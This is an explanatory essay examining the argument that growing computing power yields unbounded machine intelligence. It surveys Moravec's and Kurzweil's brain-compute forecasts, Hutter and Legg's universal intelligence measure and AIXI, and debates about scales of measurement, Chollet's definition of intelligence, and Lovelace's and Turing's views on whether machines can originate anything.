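# Whether growth in computing power yields unbounded machine intelligence

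## What is the claim that more computing power yields unbounded intelligence?

Computers have become faster and cheaper for as long as they have existed. Since the 1970s, a number of engineers and mathematicians have concluded from this that machine intelligence will reach the human level, pass it and keep rising. In *Power and Presence*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1998) gives the basic premise, that the growth of computing power sets the pace at which intelligent machines arrive. Leopold Aschenbrenner makes a recent version of the argument in his essay *Situational Awareness*. According to Nautilus' *A Reality Check on Superhuman AI*, he argues that computing clusters are growing, algorithms are improving and neither is close to its limit, so performance will keep rising exponentially for some years.

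Written out as premises, the full argument runs:

1. The computing power available to machines keeps growing.
2. More computing power makes machines more capable.
3. Nothing stops either the growth or the gains.
4. So machine intelligence has no limit.

Hardly anyone defends the claim in this simple form. Aschenbrenner's version, for example, covers only a few years. The claim's premises need different kinds of evidence, and it is easy to treat support for one as support for all of them.

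Premise 1 depends on how far computing power can grow and whether machines can speed its growth. Premise 2 depends partly on measuring how much ability more computing power adds. It also faces the objection in principle that a machine may be able to reason only about what its designers specify. If so, a faster machine would only arrive sooner at what they had already put in. This objection raises the further questions of whether a computation can yield knowledge that nobody put into it, how machines came to beat human experts at games, and whether models trained on human writing are limited to what humans know. Premise 3 depends on whether there is a highest possible intelligence and on what no amount of computing power could achieve.

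The third premise must rule out gains that shrink so fast that ability stays below a limit, as well as gains that stop. Suppose each doubling of computing power adds half as much ability as the doubling before it. Ability then rises forever, but the total gain never reaches twice the gain from the first doubling.

### Compute, and what programs do with it

"Compute" is the field's shorthand for the computing power that an AI system uses. The usual unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is one addition or multiplication of the kind of number that computers use for fractions and very large quantities. Total FLOP measures the work done in a job, while FLOP per second measures the speed of hardware. Writers in the 1980s and 1990s more often used MIPS, or millions of instructions per second. An instruction is not quite an arithmetic operation, but the difference hardly matters for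 estimates that may be wrong by a factor of ten.

Moore's law is named after Gordon Moore of the chip maker Intel. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2001) says Moore noted in the mid-1970s that engineers could fit twice as many transistors on a chip every 24 months. This is an observation about an industry, not a law of nature. Many people also use the name for the falling price of computing in general, which is what interested Kurzweil. He plotted 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century and found that speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. He expected Moore's law in its original sense to end by 2019 and another technique, such as three-dimensional chips, to take over, as transistors had taken over from vacuum tubes. Growth could therefore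 continue after one technique reaches its limit, though past replacements do not guarantee another.

How a machine uses its compute depends on whether a person wrote the program's rules by hand or the program learned from examples. To make a learned program, a person writes a general procedure that adjusts a large set of numbers, the parameters, until the program's output fits the examples. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) describes how faster hardware made learned programs worth writing for the task of reading printed text. At the end of the 1980s, on machines of about 10 MIPS, programmers built detectors for the parts of letters by hand. Once machines passed 100 MIPS, programs appeared that could learn unusual typefaces from examples, and the best later ones learned everything that way. Moravec's explanation was that programs of this size weigh many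 hypotheses with many parameters, and a learning procedure sets those parameters better than an overburdened programmer can.

Learning also splits the work into training, which fits the parameters, and inference, which runs the finished program. Moravec recognized early that this split was economical, because large computers at a factory could process the examples once and every robot sold could run a copy of the result on a modest processor. Developers of present-day AI models can use more compute at either stage. Extra compute at inference lets a finished model reason for longer or make more attempts at a problem.

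In search, a program works through possible moves or answers, follows their consequences and keeps the best. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, searched with special chips whose speed Moravec estimated as equivalent to 3 million MIPS. In reinforcement learning, a program acts, receives a score, and changes its parameters so that actions that led to high scores become more likely. Someone has to supply the score but doesn't have to show the program the right action.

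### From Good's machine to the price of a brain

The statistician I. J. Good (1965) gave the subject its founding argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. This argument did not rest on a hardware trend, though Good estimated that computers had a pulse rate perhaps a million times the brain's and expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain vast artificial neural circuitry. He also thought its builders would first have to understand more about the brain, or about thought, or both. He forecast that the machine would more likely than not exist before the end of the twentieth century, but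 it did not.

The claim's projected growth in computing power comes from Moravec. In the early 1970s he was working on stereoscopic vision for robots, and his laboratory's mainframe was far too slow for it. Moravec (2004) recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that he then estimated the brain's switching operations at roughly a trillion (10¹²) per second, a million times what AI researchers had available. His adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, believed that existing computers were fast enough and that the field lacked theory. In the late 1970s, Moravec argued in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* that engineers could close the millionfold gap in ten years.

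They did not, and Moravec's explanation bears on premise 1, because falling prices lead to more computing power only if someone spends the money. The price of computing fell on schedule, but the machines on AI researchers' desks stayed at about 1 MIPS until around 1990, because laboratories bought cheaper machines instead of more powerful ones and nobody funded an Apollo-scale project.

Moravec's later estimates started from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because researchers understood its function and robot vision programs did similar work. In the 1998 version, the retina makes about a million detections of edges and motion, ten times a second. A vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, which comes to 1,000 MIPS. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it should take 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions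 per second. Moravec found support in chess, where Deep Blue played about as well as Kasparov with one thirtieth of that power. He thought it plausible that a human brain works at one thirtieth efficiency when playing chess. This is a loose check, because an estimate of the brain several times higher or lower would also have passed it.

Ray Solomonoff's *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985) combined the price trend with Good's loop. Solomonoff guessed that hardware with the computing power of a brain cost ten million dollars, and that the price halved every four years. Ten thousand such machines, which he reckoned would equal all the world's computer scientists, would cost 100 billion dollars in 1985 and 100 million forty years later. Once artificial researchers matched the human ones in number, progress would double in speed, the halving time would drop to two years, and each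 speedup would bring on the next. With spending of ten million dollars a year, his equations reach infinity about eleven years after that point. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence came before 2005 or after 2030, a forecast based largely on the hardware trend.

Kurzweil estimated the brain's computing power by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections per neuron and 200 calculations per second per connection, to get 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, an appendix to his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, he used 10¹⁶ for a simulation of what the brain's regions do, and about 10¹⁹ for one that follows the details of every neuron and connection.

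| Estimate | Brain's capacity, operations per second | Forecast for the hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec, early 1970s | 10¹² | about ten years, for a few billion dollars |
| Moravec, mid-1980s | 10¹³ | a $10,000 computer by 2020 or 2030 |
| Moravec, 1998 | 10¹⁴ | cheap machines in the 2020s |
| Kurzweil, 2001 | 2 × 10¹⁶ | $1,000 of computing around 2023 |
| *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, 2005 | 10¹⁶ | $1,000 of computing around 2023 |

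The estimates differ by a factor of more than ten thousand, yet the later forecasts fall within a few years of each other. Kurzweil pointed out that under exponential growth, even a large error in estimating the brain's computing power changes the forecast date only slightly. For example, Moravec's 1998 figure and Kurzweil's 2001 figure differ by a factor of 200, which is fewer than eight doublings, or under eight years at one doubling a year.

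All of these forecasts give dates for hardware, and none of the forecasters held that a fast enough computer would be intelligent whatever program it ran. Kurzweil called the brain's computing capacity "necessary but not sufficient" and proposed to get the software by scanning the brain and copying its design. Solomonoff thought the worst bottleneck was a general theory of problem solving, which he said might take anything from one year to fifty. Moravec assumed very efficient programs in his estimate. The early literature therefore contains only a qualified form of premise 2, that more compute makes machines more capable if someone, or some learning procedure, finds the programs to use it.

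### The sceptic's reply

Some writers reject premise 2 even in that form. In *AI Just Needs a Bigger Truck!* (2018), Robert Marks tells of a man who buys tomatoes at two dollars a pound, sells them at one, and hears from his accountant that he needs a bigger truck. Marks argues that computers can only calculate, just as trucks can only haul. He appeals to the Church–Turing thesis, on which anything that today's fastest computers do could in principle have run on the simple machine that Alan Turing described in the 1930s. He concludes that more speed brings answers sooner but adds no new ideas. Marks, an engineer at Baylor University, writes for Mind Matters, which ID the Future's *Irreducible Intelligence* identifies as a production of the Discovery Institute, a think tank best known for promoting intelligent design. Marks (2026) still maintains that AI "will never possess emotions, creativity,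 or understanding". His colleague Eric Holloway goes further in Mind Matters' *Computers Are Getting Faster But Are They Getting Smarter?* (2021), concluding that no computer will ever be smart. He counts a system as smart only if it can produce unexpected output even when we fully know its parts and their interactions. Both writers rely on what can be called the specification argument, that a machine can reason only about what its designers specified, which descends from an objection Ada Lovelace made in the nineteenth century.

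If Marks is right, measurements of progress matter little, because his argument applies at every computing speed. The psychologist Gary Marcus, whom Mind Matters' *Bigger computers do not just start acting like minds* (2025) quotes with approval, makes a different objection. He says the so-called scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to its compute and data, are hypotheses drawn from historical trends and will not lead language models to general intelligence. Test results can support or weaken that claim. The Church–Turing thesis concerns what a machine can compute given unlimited time and memory, so it does not distinguish an answer that takes a second from one that takes a billion years, though the difference matters greatly to anyone who wants to use the answer.

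### Three senses of "unbounded"

People who argue about unbounded intelligence often mean different things by it. The weakest sense is intelligence far above any human's, which is what Good described. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, uses "intelligence explosion" in a similar sense, to mean rapidly increasing intelligence far beyond the human level. Intelligence could be unbounded in this sense and still have a ceiling, provided that the ceiling is high.

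A second sense is "rising for ever with no maximum", so that whatever level a machine reaches, a later one goes higher. Step 4 of the argument needs this sense. It does not imply the first sense, since intelligence could rise for ever towards the human level without passing it. Kurzweil seems to hold this view when he calls the resources for technological growth "relatively unbounded". But he also allows that the capacity of matter and energy to support intelligence will become an issue within a couple of centuries, and that computation will grow only until it saturates the universe.

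In the strongest sense, "unbounded" means that machine intelligence becomes infinite by a fixed date. Hutter reserves the term "intelligence singularity" for this and distinguishes it from a speed singularity, in which only the computing resources become infinite. Intelligence would become infinite through Solomonoff's loop, in which each doubling of computing speed takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time.

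Few writers defend the claim literally, even among those whose equations produce infinite growth. Solomonoff warned that infinities like his usually mean, in science, that the equations no longer hold, and he settled for growth by a factor of at least 100 over the eleven years. Kurzweil, who helped popularise the word "singularity", wrote in 2001 that growth rates would stay finite though extraordinarily large, and in the 2005 appendix that he found infinite knowledge hard to imagine given finite matter and energy. Hutter expects the laws of physics to prevent a singularity in the strict mathematical sense, but he adds that today's computers are so far below the physical limits that turning the planet into the best possible computer would be a reasonable approximation to one.

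Disproving the claim in its third sense therefore does little to weaken these authors' forecasts, which mostly concern the first. The second sense is harder to settle, because whether intelligence can rise without a maximum depends on how one defines intelligence and whether a measure of it has a highest value.

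## Is there a highest possible intelligence?

Some tasks have a best possible performance, and a machine that reaches it can't do better with more computing power. Hutter's simplest example is a world that contains only games of tic-tac-toe, where the goal is to win or, failing that, to draw. The game has strategies that never lose, and programs can learn them through repeated play. Two players who never lose may still differ in how often they beat a careless opponent. But the number of strategies is finite, so for any given set of opponents at least one strategy does best, and a program that has found it would play no better on any faster computer.

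Machines have also reached the highest possible level of play in checkers, a far larger game. In 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer and his colleagues at the University of Alberta finished a computer proof that checkers is a draw if neither side makes a mistake. A program that follows the proof cannot lose, so no future program can do better than draw against it.

Chess also has a best strategy in principle. A program could find it by following every possible line of play to the end of the game, then working backwards on the assumption that each side always picks its best move. No existing computer can finish that calculation. Hutter thinks the universe might hold enough matter to build a perfect chess player, but probably not a perfect Go player, and he notes that it is easy to design a game too large for any computer the accessible universe could supply. In such games, programs can keep getting closer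 to perfect play without ever reaching it.

The real world is much richer than chess, perhaps without limit. Hutter says intelligence in such an open world may have no ceiling, though he doesn't think this follows from the world's richness. Settling the question requires a measure of intelligence that covers more than a single game.

### Universal intelligence and AIXI

*A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2006) starts from an informal definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turns it into a formal measure. On each turn, an agent sends an action to an environment, which sends back an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. The agent tries to collect as much reward as it can. An environment can give reward for anything, from winning a game to solving a puzzle, so this setup covers any goal that someone can write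 down as a score.

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, then define the universal intelligence Υ of an agent π as

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over every environment μ in a set E. The terms mean the following:

- **π** is the agent, a rule that chooses the next action from everything that has happened so far.
- **E** contains every environment that a computer program can describe. It includes environments that behave randomly, because the program only has to compute the probabilities.
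- **V(π, μ)** is the total reward that the agent can expect in environment μ. E contains only environments whose rewards, added up over all time, never exceed 1.
- **K(μ)** is the complexity of the environment: the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on some chosen computer, the reference machine. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, because a short program can print it with a loop. A long random string has high complexity.
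- **2^(−K(μ))** is the weight that the environment gets in the sum. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.

The measure weights environments because an infinite number of them cannot all count equally, and because Legg and Hutter want to reward agents that prefer simple explanations. Most people asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 answer 10. The polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits the same four numbers but gives 58 as the fifth. Intelligence tests count 10 as correct, and this measure in effect does the same.

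Υ can't exceed 1, because no V exceeds 1 and the weights add up to at most 1. The limit on the weights follows from treating them as probabilities. If each bit of a program is chosen by a coin flip, the chance of producing one particular program of K bits is 2^(−K). The reference machine accepts no program that is the beginning of another, so the flips can produce only one accepted program, and the chances add up to at most 1. Leike and Hutter (2015) show in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that every score lies strictly between 0 and 1. The set of environments contains a "heaven", which always gives full reward and so keeps every agent's score above 0, and a "hell", which never gives any reward and so keeps every score below 1.

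The agent with the highest score is AIXI, which Hutter had defined some years earlier. Before each action, AIXI calculates how likely each environment in the set is, given its weight and everything that has happened so far. It then picks the action with the highest expected reward across every possible future in those environments. No computer can run AIXI exactly, because no program can compute K for every environment. Even if K were known, the calculation over all possible futures would be far from feasible.

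AIXI has the highest average performance across environments, but it isn't the best in every environment. Legg and Hutter describe a game in which a questioner points to one $10 note after another and asks "Yes or No?" Answering "Yes" wins the note each time until the thirteenth, when the questioner shoots the player for it. An intelligent player will have learned to answer "Yes" and will die, while a less intelligent one who missed the pattern may answer "No" and survive.

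Leike and Hutter prove that computable agents can score arbitrarily close to AIXI. Their proof uses an agent that follows a stored list of what AIXI would do for the first k steps, with k large enough that later rewards hardly count. Such a list exists for every k, but no single program can produce them all, because it would then be computing AIXI, which no program can do. On this measure, there is therefore no most intelligent machine. For any program, another scores higher, but all of them score below AIXI, so machine intelligence can keep rising forever without reaching that limit.

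This is weak evidence that intelligence has a ceiling, though, because the measure has one by design. Legg and Hutter cap the total reward at 1 to keep the sums finite and to avoid needing a separate rule for weighing early rewards against late ones. The exact range is a convention, and *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) uses −1 to 1. But with any cap, a goal that has no best result fits the measure only after someone rescales its results to fit the range. If the goal is to find as many prime numbers as possible, one could score n primes as n/(n+1), which approaches 1 as n grows. The ceiling then comes from the scoring rule, since an agent can always find another prime.

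### How far below the ceiling are humans?

A ceiling on intelligence would refute forecasts like Good's if it were just above the human level, but would hardly matter to them if it were far above. Legg and Hutter can place some simple programs on their scale. Deep Blue scores very low because it can only play chess, which has a small weight. A program that keeps a table of which actions led to reward, and usually repeats the best of them, scores higher. Programs that have a longer memory or can look two steps ahead score higher still. But Legg and Hutter decline to place humans, whose brains are largely specialised for information from human senses.

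Hutter doubts that human intelligence is close to the maximum, though he says he can't rule it out. He extrapolates from the fact that dogs are more intelligent than worms and humans more intelligent than dogs, and sees nothing to suggest that the series stops with us. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, the computer scientist Toby Walsh (2016) agrees that there is no reason to put human intelligence at the limit, but sees little reason why the limit must be far above it. He argues that complex systems sometimes have limits that nobody would have derived from physics. His example is Dunbar's number, a limit of 100 to 250 stable relationships per person, based on an observed link between brain size and group size in primates. Both arguments are analogies, and neither estimates how high the limit on intelligence is.

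The choice of reference machine makes the ranking still less certain. Changing the machine changes the complexity of any environment by no more than a fixed number of bits, but each bit changes the environment's weight by a factor of two. Leike and Hutter use this to construct a machine that gives most of the weight to an environment where the agent permanently loses all reward as soon as it departs from some arbitrary behaviour. An AIXI built on that machine sticks to the behaviour as long as it expects even a modest reward from it. Scored on an ordinary machine, this AIXI can come arbitrarily close to the minimum. Conversely, every computable agent, even one that does nothing, scores almost the maximum on some reference machine. Leike and Hutter conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective".

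The obvious remedy is to use a simple reference machine. Legg and Hutter suggested this, and the computer scientist Bill Hibbard (2014), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, agrees that choosing the machine with the fewest internal states may help. Legg and Hutter also expected that switching between simple machines would make little difference to very capable agents. So far nobody has shown which machine is the natural one. Leike and Hutter describe a failed attempt to find a stable balance among machines based on how easily they simulate one another; no such balance exists. Every choice of machine still leaves a top score below 1 and an AIXI that reaches it, but the choice affects which other agents score near the top, which is what a forecaster wants to know.

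### The same progress on different scales

Even when everyone agrees on how to rank intelligences, the numbers assigned to them are partly a matter of choice. Hutter imagines chess programs that improve steadily. The perfect program has intelligence I = 1, and at every time t before 1 the best existing program has I = t. The programs therefore approach perfection at a constant rate and reach it at time 1, with no explosion. If the same programs are measured by 1/(1−I) instead, a program at 0.5 scores 2, one at 0.9 scores 10, and one at 0.99 scores 100. The score goes to infinity as t approaches 1, which is a finite-time singularity caused entirely by the change of scale.

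Hutter finds the original scale more natural, since a program that moves up by 0.001 is only slightly better. But he also sees a case for the other scale, because in a society of agents that are all close to AIXI, a tiny advantage might decide which of them survives.

The stretched scale also has everyday uses. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) compares rating an AI system by the percentage of answers it gets right with rating it by the mean time between failures, a measure engineers use for equipment. If a system does a fraction I of its tasks correctly, it averages 1/(1−I) tasks per failure, which is Hutter's formula.

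| Tasks done correctly | Average number of tasks per failure |
|---|---|
| 90% | 10 |
| 99% | 100 |
| 99.9% | 1,000 |
| 100% | infinite |

The right-hand column, where the step from 99% to 99.9% is a tenfold improvement, matters to someone who wants to leave the system unattended. But when that column reaches infinity, the system has only stopped making mistakes on this kind of task. Ord compares this to the "coordinate singularities" of physics. Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 description of a black hole contained an infinity at the event horizon, and physicists took decades to establish that it came from his choice of coordinates.

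Ord applies the point to the time horizon, a widely used measure of AI progress from the research organisation METR. It rates a system by the length of the tasks it can complete, measured by how long they take a skilled human. A system with an infinite time horizon would be perfectly reliable on the kinds of computer task in METR's test, however long the task. It might still be poor at learning from experience or at creative work, and another system might do the same tasks with much less compute.

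Elo ratings, the usual scale for chess and Go, raise a milder version of the problem. The model behind them gives each player a strength, and a player with ten times another's strength has ten-to-one odds of beating them. The Elo rating is the logarithm of that strength, scaled so that a factor of ten equals 400 points. Programs that gain 400 points every ten years are therefore improving linearly in Elo and exponentially in strength. Ord objects to papers that contrast "merely linear" progress in chess with exponential progress elsewhere, because the same chess results can be described either way. Walsh raises the same objection to forecasts of exponentially growing intelligence.

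Strength grows without bound if and only if its logarithm does. Ord calls two measures "similar" when they agree in this way. Strength and Elo are similar, but percentage correct and mean time between failures are not similar to each other. Whether progress counts as exponential therefore depends on fairly minor choices of scale. Whether it is unbounded depends less on the choice of scale, but switching between dissimilar measures can still change the answer.

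The Elo scale has no upper limit, but the ratings possible in a particular game can have one. Suppose an opponent draws one game of checkers in fifty against a perfect player and loses the rest. The opponent takes 1% of the points, so the perfect player leads by about 800 Elo points and can never lead by more. Even someone who moves at random will very occasionally draw, so if ratings behave as the Elo model assumes, the gap between random play and perfect play is finite.

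Other measures have no top. In 2011 Hibbard proposed grading an agent by the hardest level it can pass in an endless series of ever harder sets of environments. *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent* (2019) uses ordinals, which continue the counting numbers past infinity: after 1, 2, 3 and all the rest comes ω, then ω + 1, with no last one. This scale provides an argument against an intelligence explosion, because although ordinals go up without end, counting down from any of them takes only a finite number of steps. The paper proves that if one agent "totally endorses" another (roughly, it understands how the other works and knows that what the other knows is true), then the endorsing agent has the higher ordinal. So there can be no endless chain of machines in which each totally endorses the next. A chain of designers could escape this limit by building successors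 they don't fully understand, as people who train large neural networks already do.

### Speed and intelligence

The forecasts that began with Moravec count operations per second, so they are primarily about speed. Hutter uses a virtual world to show how little speed may achieve. If both the inhabitants and their surroundings run on a faster computer, the inhabitants notice no change, because events around them speed up as much as their thinking does. If they can see outside, the outside world appears to slow down. If computing speed rose steeply enough, an endless future for them would fit into a finite time for us, and the outside world would seem to them to stop. This would be a speed singularity, but the inhabitants would be no more intelligent than before.

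The result is different if only the agent or only the environment speeds up. A faster agent in an unchanged environment has more time to think between observations, so its decisions should improve, although Hutter suspects a limit to how much extra thinking about the same information can help. A faster environment gives the agent more information per decision and less time to think about it. Extra computing power might also be used to support a larger population, which would make no individual more intelligent but might make the population as a whole more intelligent, as ant colonies seem more intelligent than ants. Hutter is cautious about this because he sees no clear link between the number of people involved in a decision and its quality.

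Walsh argues that intelligence takes more than speed. Adapting an example from Vinge, he says that a dog that thinks faster is still unlikely to play chess. In his view, intelligence also takes years of experience and training, and a higher clock speed may not replace them.

The dog example is a good argument against speed alone, but it is less persuasive against computing power, because the dog's brain keeps running the same program. Developers can use more compute to run a different program, with a larger network or more training data. Walsh himself accepts that neural networks became good at recognising speech largely because they grew and learned from more data, which took more processing power. A faster computer can also change a single program's answer. In a timed chess game, it searches further ahead and may choose a better move. Hutter points out that many AI algorithms improve in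 this way the longer they run, but that on realistic learning problems they usually level off below the best possible result. AIXI would not level off, but it needs infinite compute.

A machine's universal intelligence score does not depend on its speed. The measure treats the agent as a rule that turns a history into an action, and the environment waits for as long as the agent takes. Two programs that always choose the same actions get the same score, even if one needs a second and the other a century. Extra compute can therefore raise the score only by changing the machine's actions. Most real environments don't wait, so a late action can be useless, as when an evacuation plan arrives after the flood.

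Walsh's paper is mainly about runaway growth. He expected machines to pass human intelligence within 30 or 40 years but did not expect runaway growth to follow, partly because being good at a task is different from being good at improving one's own ability to learn. He wrote that deep learning had transformed speech recognition but had not improved deep learning itself, and that improving it still took human researchers a great deal of effort. That was a fair description in 2016, but by 2026 Ord could list small exceptions, including AI systems that had found a more efficient way to multiply matrices and had helped write the code for new AI systems.

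### Is intelligence an amount of ability?

All the measures so far rate an agent by what it can do. The AI researcher François Chollet argued in 2019 that this is the wrong measure. As Ord summarises the view, intelligence is the ability to learn a wide variety of skills efficiently, so we should measure capability per unit of input. Inputs include training data, knowledge that the designers built in, and compute in both training and inference. On this definition, a developer who uses ten times the compute to get twice the skill has made a more capable but less intelligent system. If Chollet is right, premise 2 of the argument for unbounded intelligence is therefore doubtful.

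Legg and Hutter had answered an earlier version of this idea. They quote several definitions of intelligence that mention limited resources, including Kurzweil's, which defines it as the optimal use of limited resources to achieve goals. They call adding this condition "either superfluous, or wrong". If resources are always limited, the condition is unnecessary. And if someone discovered a vastly more powerful kind of computer, it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent just because they used so much computing power. A rat that could learn and solve problems as well as a human would not count as more intelligent than the human because its brain was smaller.

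The rat example is a strong reply about compute but a weaker one about data. A student who grasps a method from two examples seems brighter than one who needs two thousand, even if both end up with the same skill. Legg and Hutter partly agree, since an agent that learns from fewer observations starts to collect reward sooner and so has a higher universal intelligence. The remaining disagreement is over whether an agent should be rated lower for using more computing power. Capability is the relevant quantity for forecasting what machines will be able to do, while Chollet's ratio is better for judging whether a high score reflects a good learner or large resources.

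A more radical objection is that intelligence doesn't come in amounts. An essay in the newsletter Notes from the Circus bases this on a 1997 paper by Joel Michell, who held that an attribute is a quantity only if its instances can be ordered and also added, so that a larger amount consists of smaller ones. Length passes this test, but Michell argued that psychologists assigned numbers to intelligence without checking whether it does. An IQ score measures how far someone is from the average of a reference group, and a person who scores 140 does not have twice as much of anything as a person who scores 70. The essay compares IQ to the Mohs scale, which ranks minerals by which of them scratches which. Corundum is one step above topaz and about twice as hard, while diamond is one step above corundum and about four times as hard. Aschenbrenner treats steps in such a ranking as distances when he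 compares successive AI models to a preschooler, an elementary schooler and a smart high schooler, and then extends the line.

The best reply comes from Charles Spearman, who found in 1904 that children who scored high on one mental test usually scored high on others. He inferred that a general factor, g, lay behind all the scores, and later testing has repeatedly found the same correlation. Notes from the Circus accepts the correlation but not the inference. In 2006 Han van der Maas and his colleagues showed that a model with no general factor, in which separate abilities help one another develop, produces the same pattern. The correlation is therefore not enough to establish which explanation is right.

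If the objection is right, it undermines any claim that machine intelligence is doubling or growing exponentially. It matters less to whether intelligence has a ceiling, because that question requires only a ranking. Diamond, for example, is at the top of the Mohs scale regardless of the size of the steps below it. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) sketches a ranking of this kind for agents. It treats environments as voters that decide which of two agents is more intelligent, without giving either agent a number.

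But even a ranking needs someone to decide which tasks count. Leike and Hutter prove that, across all computable environments, no agent does at least as well as another in every environment and better in some, so comparing agents this way cannot replace that decision. Wherever two agents would first act differently, an environment can reward either choice forever and punish the other forever, so each agent does better in some environments. By that standard, AIXI is no better than an agent that acts at random. Whether there is a highest intelligence, and which agents come near it, therefore depends on how much weight each task gets, which mathematics alone does not determine.

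## Can a machine reason only about what its designers specify?

Even if the ceiling on intelligence is far above the human level, machines might never get near it if they can reason only about what their designers specify. If this specification argument is right, premise 2 fails for every program, however fast it runs. The argument is older than the electronic computer, and its defenders and critics have often meant different things by it.

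### Lovelace's Note G

In the 1830s the mathematician Charles Babbage planned the Analytical Engine, a general-purpose mechanical computer controlled by punched cards, but he never completed it. In 1843 Ada Lovelace published an English translation of Luigi Menabrea's description of the engine, with long notes of her own. The last of these, Note G, includes what people now call the first computer program. *Reading Note G*, an article in Digital Humanities Quarterly, discusses that program. Lovelace opens the note by warning against exaggerated ideas of the engine's powers. She wrote that it "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything". In her view, it can carry out any operations we know how to order but cannot anticipate any mathematical truth, and its purpose is to help us use what we already know.

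Lovelace still thought the engine could produce results that people did not already have. In the previous note she wrote that it could solve a formula nobody had ever worked out, as long as we know the series of operations. Her example was the Moon's orbit. Astronomers had calculated about 295 coefficients for its disturbances, and their results agreed exactly on only 101. The engine would remove the errors of calculation. She even imagined inventing arbitrary laws for series and running the engine on them to get numbers that nobody would otherwise have thought of obtaining, though she expected this to be little more than a "philosophical amusement".

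Lovelace thought people had to supply the method but not the result. Later writers usually add "only" to her remark, so that a machine can do *only* what we know how to order it to do. She probably would have accepted the addition, given the sentences around her remark. But this limit depends on what people know how to order, and one day they might know how to order a machine to learn.

### Turing's two replies

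In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Alan Turing discussed Lovelace's remark as one of nine objections to the idea that machines could think. He agreed with the physicist Douglas Hartree, who had written a year earlier that her words did not rule out a machine that learns. Lovelace had only seen no evidence of one. Turing added that Babbage's Analytical Engine was a universal computer, so with enough storage and speed, and a suitable program, it could imitate any other digital computer. If any digital computer can originate something, then the Analytical Engine could have done so too.

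Turing's first reply addressed a variant of the objection, that a machine can never take us by surprise. He wrote that machines often surprised him, largely because he did his own calculations about them in a hurried and slipshod way. He thought the objection came from assuming that anyone who has a fact in mind also has all of its consequences in mind, a mistake especially common among philosophers and mathematicians. Someone can know the rules of chess without knowing the best reply to every opening, and can learn that reply from a machine that works it out.

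The second reply was that machines could learn. Turing reached it partly by estimating how much work it would take to write the whole program by hand. He thought that a program able to pass for human in a short typed conversation would need about a billion binary digits of storage. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, so sixty people working steadily for fifty years might finish the job if they discarded nothing. He proposed instead to write a much simpler program, a "child machine", and to educate it with rewards, punishments and instructions in a symbolic language. The experimenter would try one child machine after another and keep those that learned well. Turing compared this process to evolution, with the experimenter's judgment in place of natural selection.

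Turing argued that a computer can learn even though fixed rules describe everything it will ever do, because learning changes other rules of a "less pretentious kind". He suggested the Constitution of the United States as a parallel. In a present-day neural network, the training procedure corresponds to the fixed rules, and the parameters it adjusts correspond to the changeable ones. Turing also expected that the teacher of a learning machine would often be largely ignorant of what was going on inside it, so he found it strange to say that machines can do only what we know how to order.

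Turing came close to the question of unbounded intelligence when he compared a machine to an atomic pile. On Lovelace's view, a person puts an idea into a machine, and the machine's response dies away like the sound of a piano string. The disturbance caused by a neutron entering a pile also dies away if the pile is below its critical size, but it grows if the pile is above that size. Suppose that each idea leads on average to r further ideas. If r is less than one, a single idea put in from outside produces an expected total of 1 + r + r² + ... = 1/(1 − r) ideas, which is two when r is 0.5 and ten when r is 0.9. If r is one or more, the expected total has no limit. Turing thought that most human minds were below the critical size and a small proportion above it, and he asked whether a machine could be made to go above it too. The comparison considers the number of ideas, not their quality.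 Turing called it one of his "recitations tending to produce belief" and did not claim that it proved anything.

### Wiener and Samuel in *Science*

By 1960, Arthur Samuel of IBM had written a checkers program that improved with experience. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), used the program to attack the popular belief that a machine can produce only what someone put into it. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he argued that machines "can and do transcend some of the limitations of their designers". He reported that after 10 to 20 hours of play, the program was clearly better at checkers than Samuel.

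Wiener conceded that the program could consider only a fixed list of factors, and that its originality lay in its tactics and in how much weight it gave each factor. He also conceded that people might eventually understand any machine they build. But a machine can act much faster than people can follow, so they may understand what it did only when it is too late to intervene. Sungook Hong's *Man and Machine in the 1960s* (2004) treats the essay as the start of a new way of thinking about people and machines, in which the danger comes from machines that are fast and clever as well as powerful.

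Samuel replied in *Science* that September. In a passage quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he wrote that a machine is not a genie and that, apart from the occasional malfunction, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". He argued that any intentions the machine seems to have are either the programmer's own or subsidiary ones derived from them by rules the programmer specified. According to Samuel, anyone who disagrees must either believe in magic or believe that the human will is an illusion and that people act as mechanically as machines.

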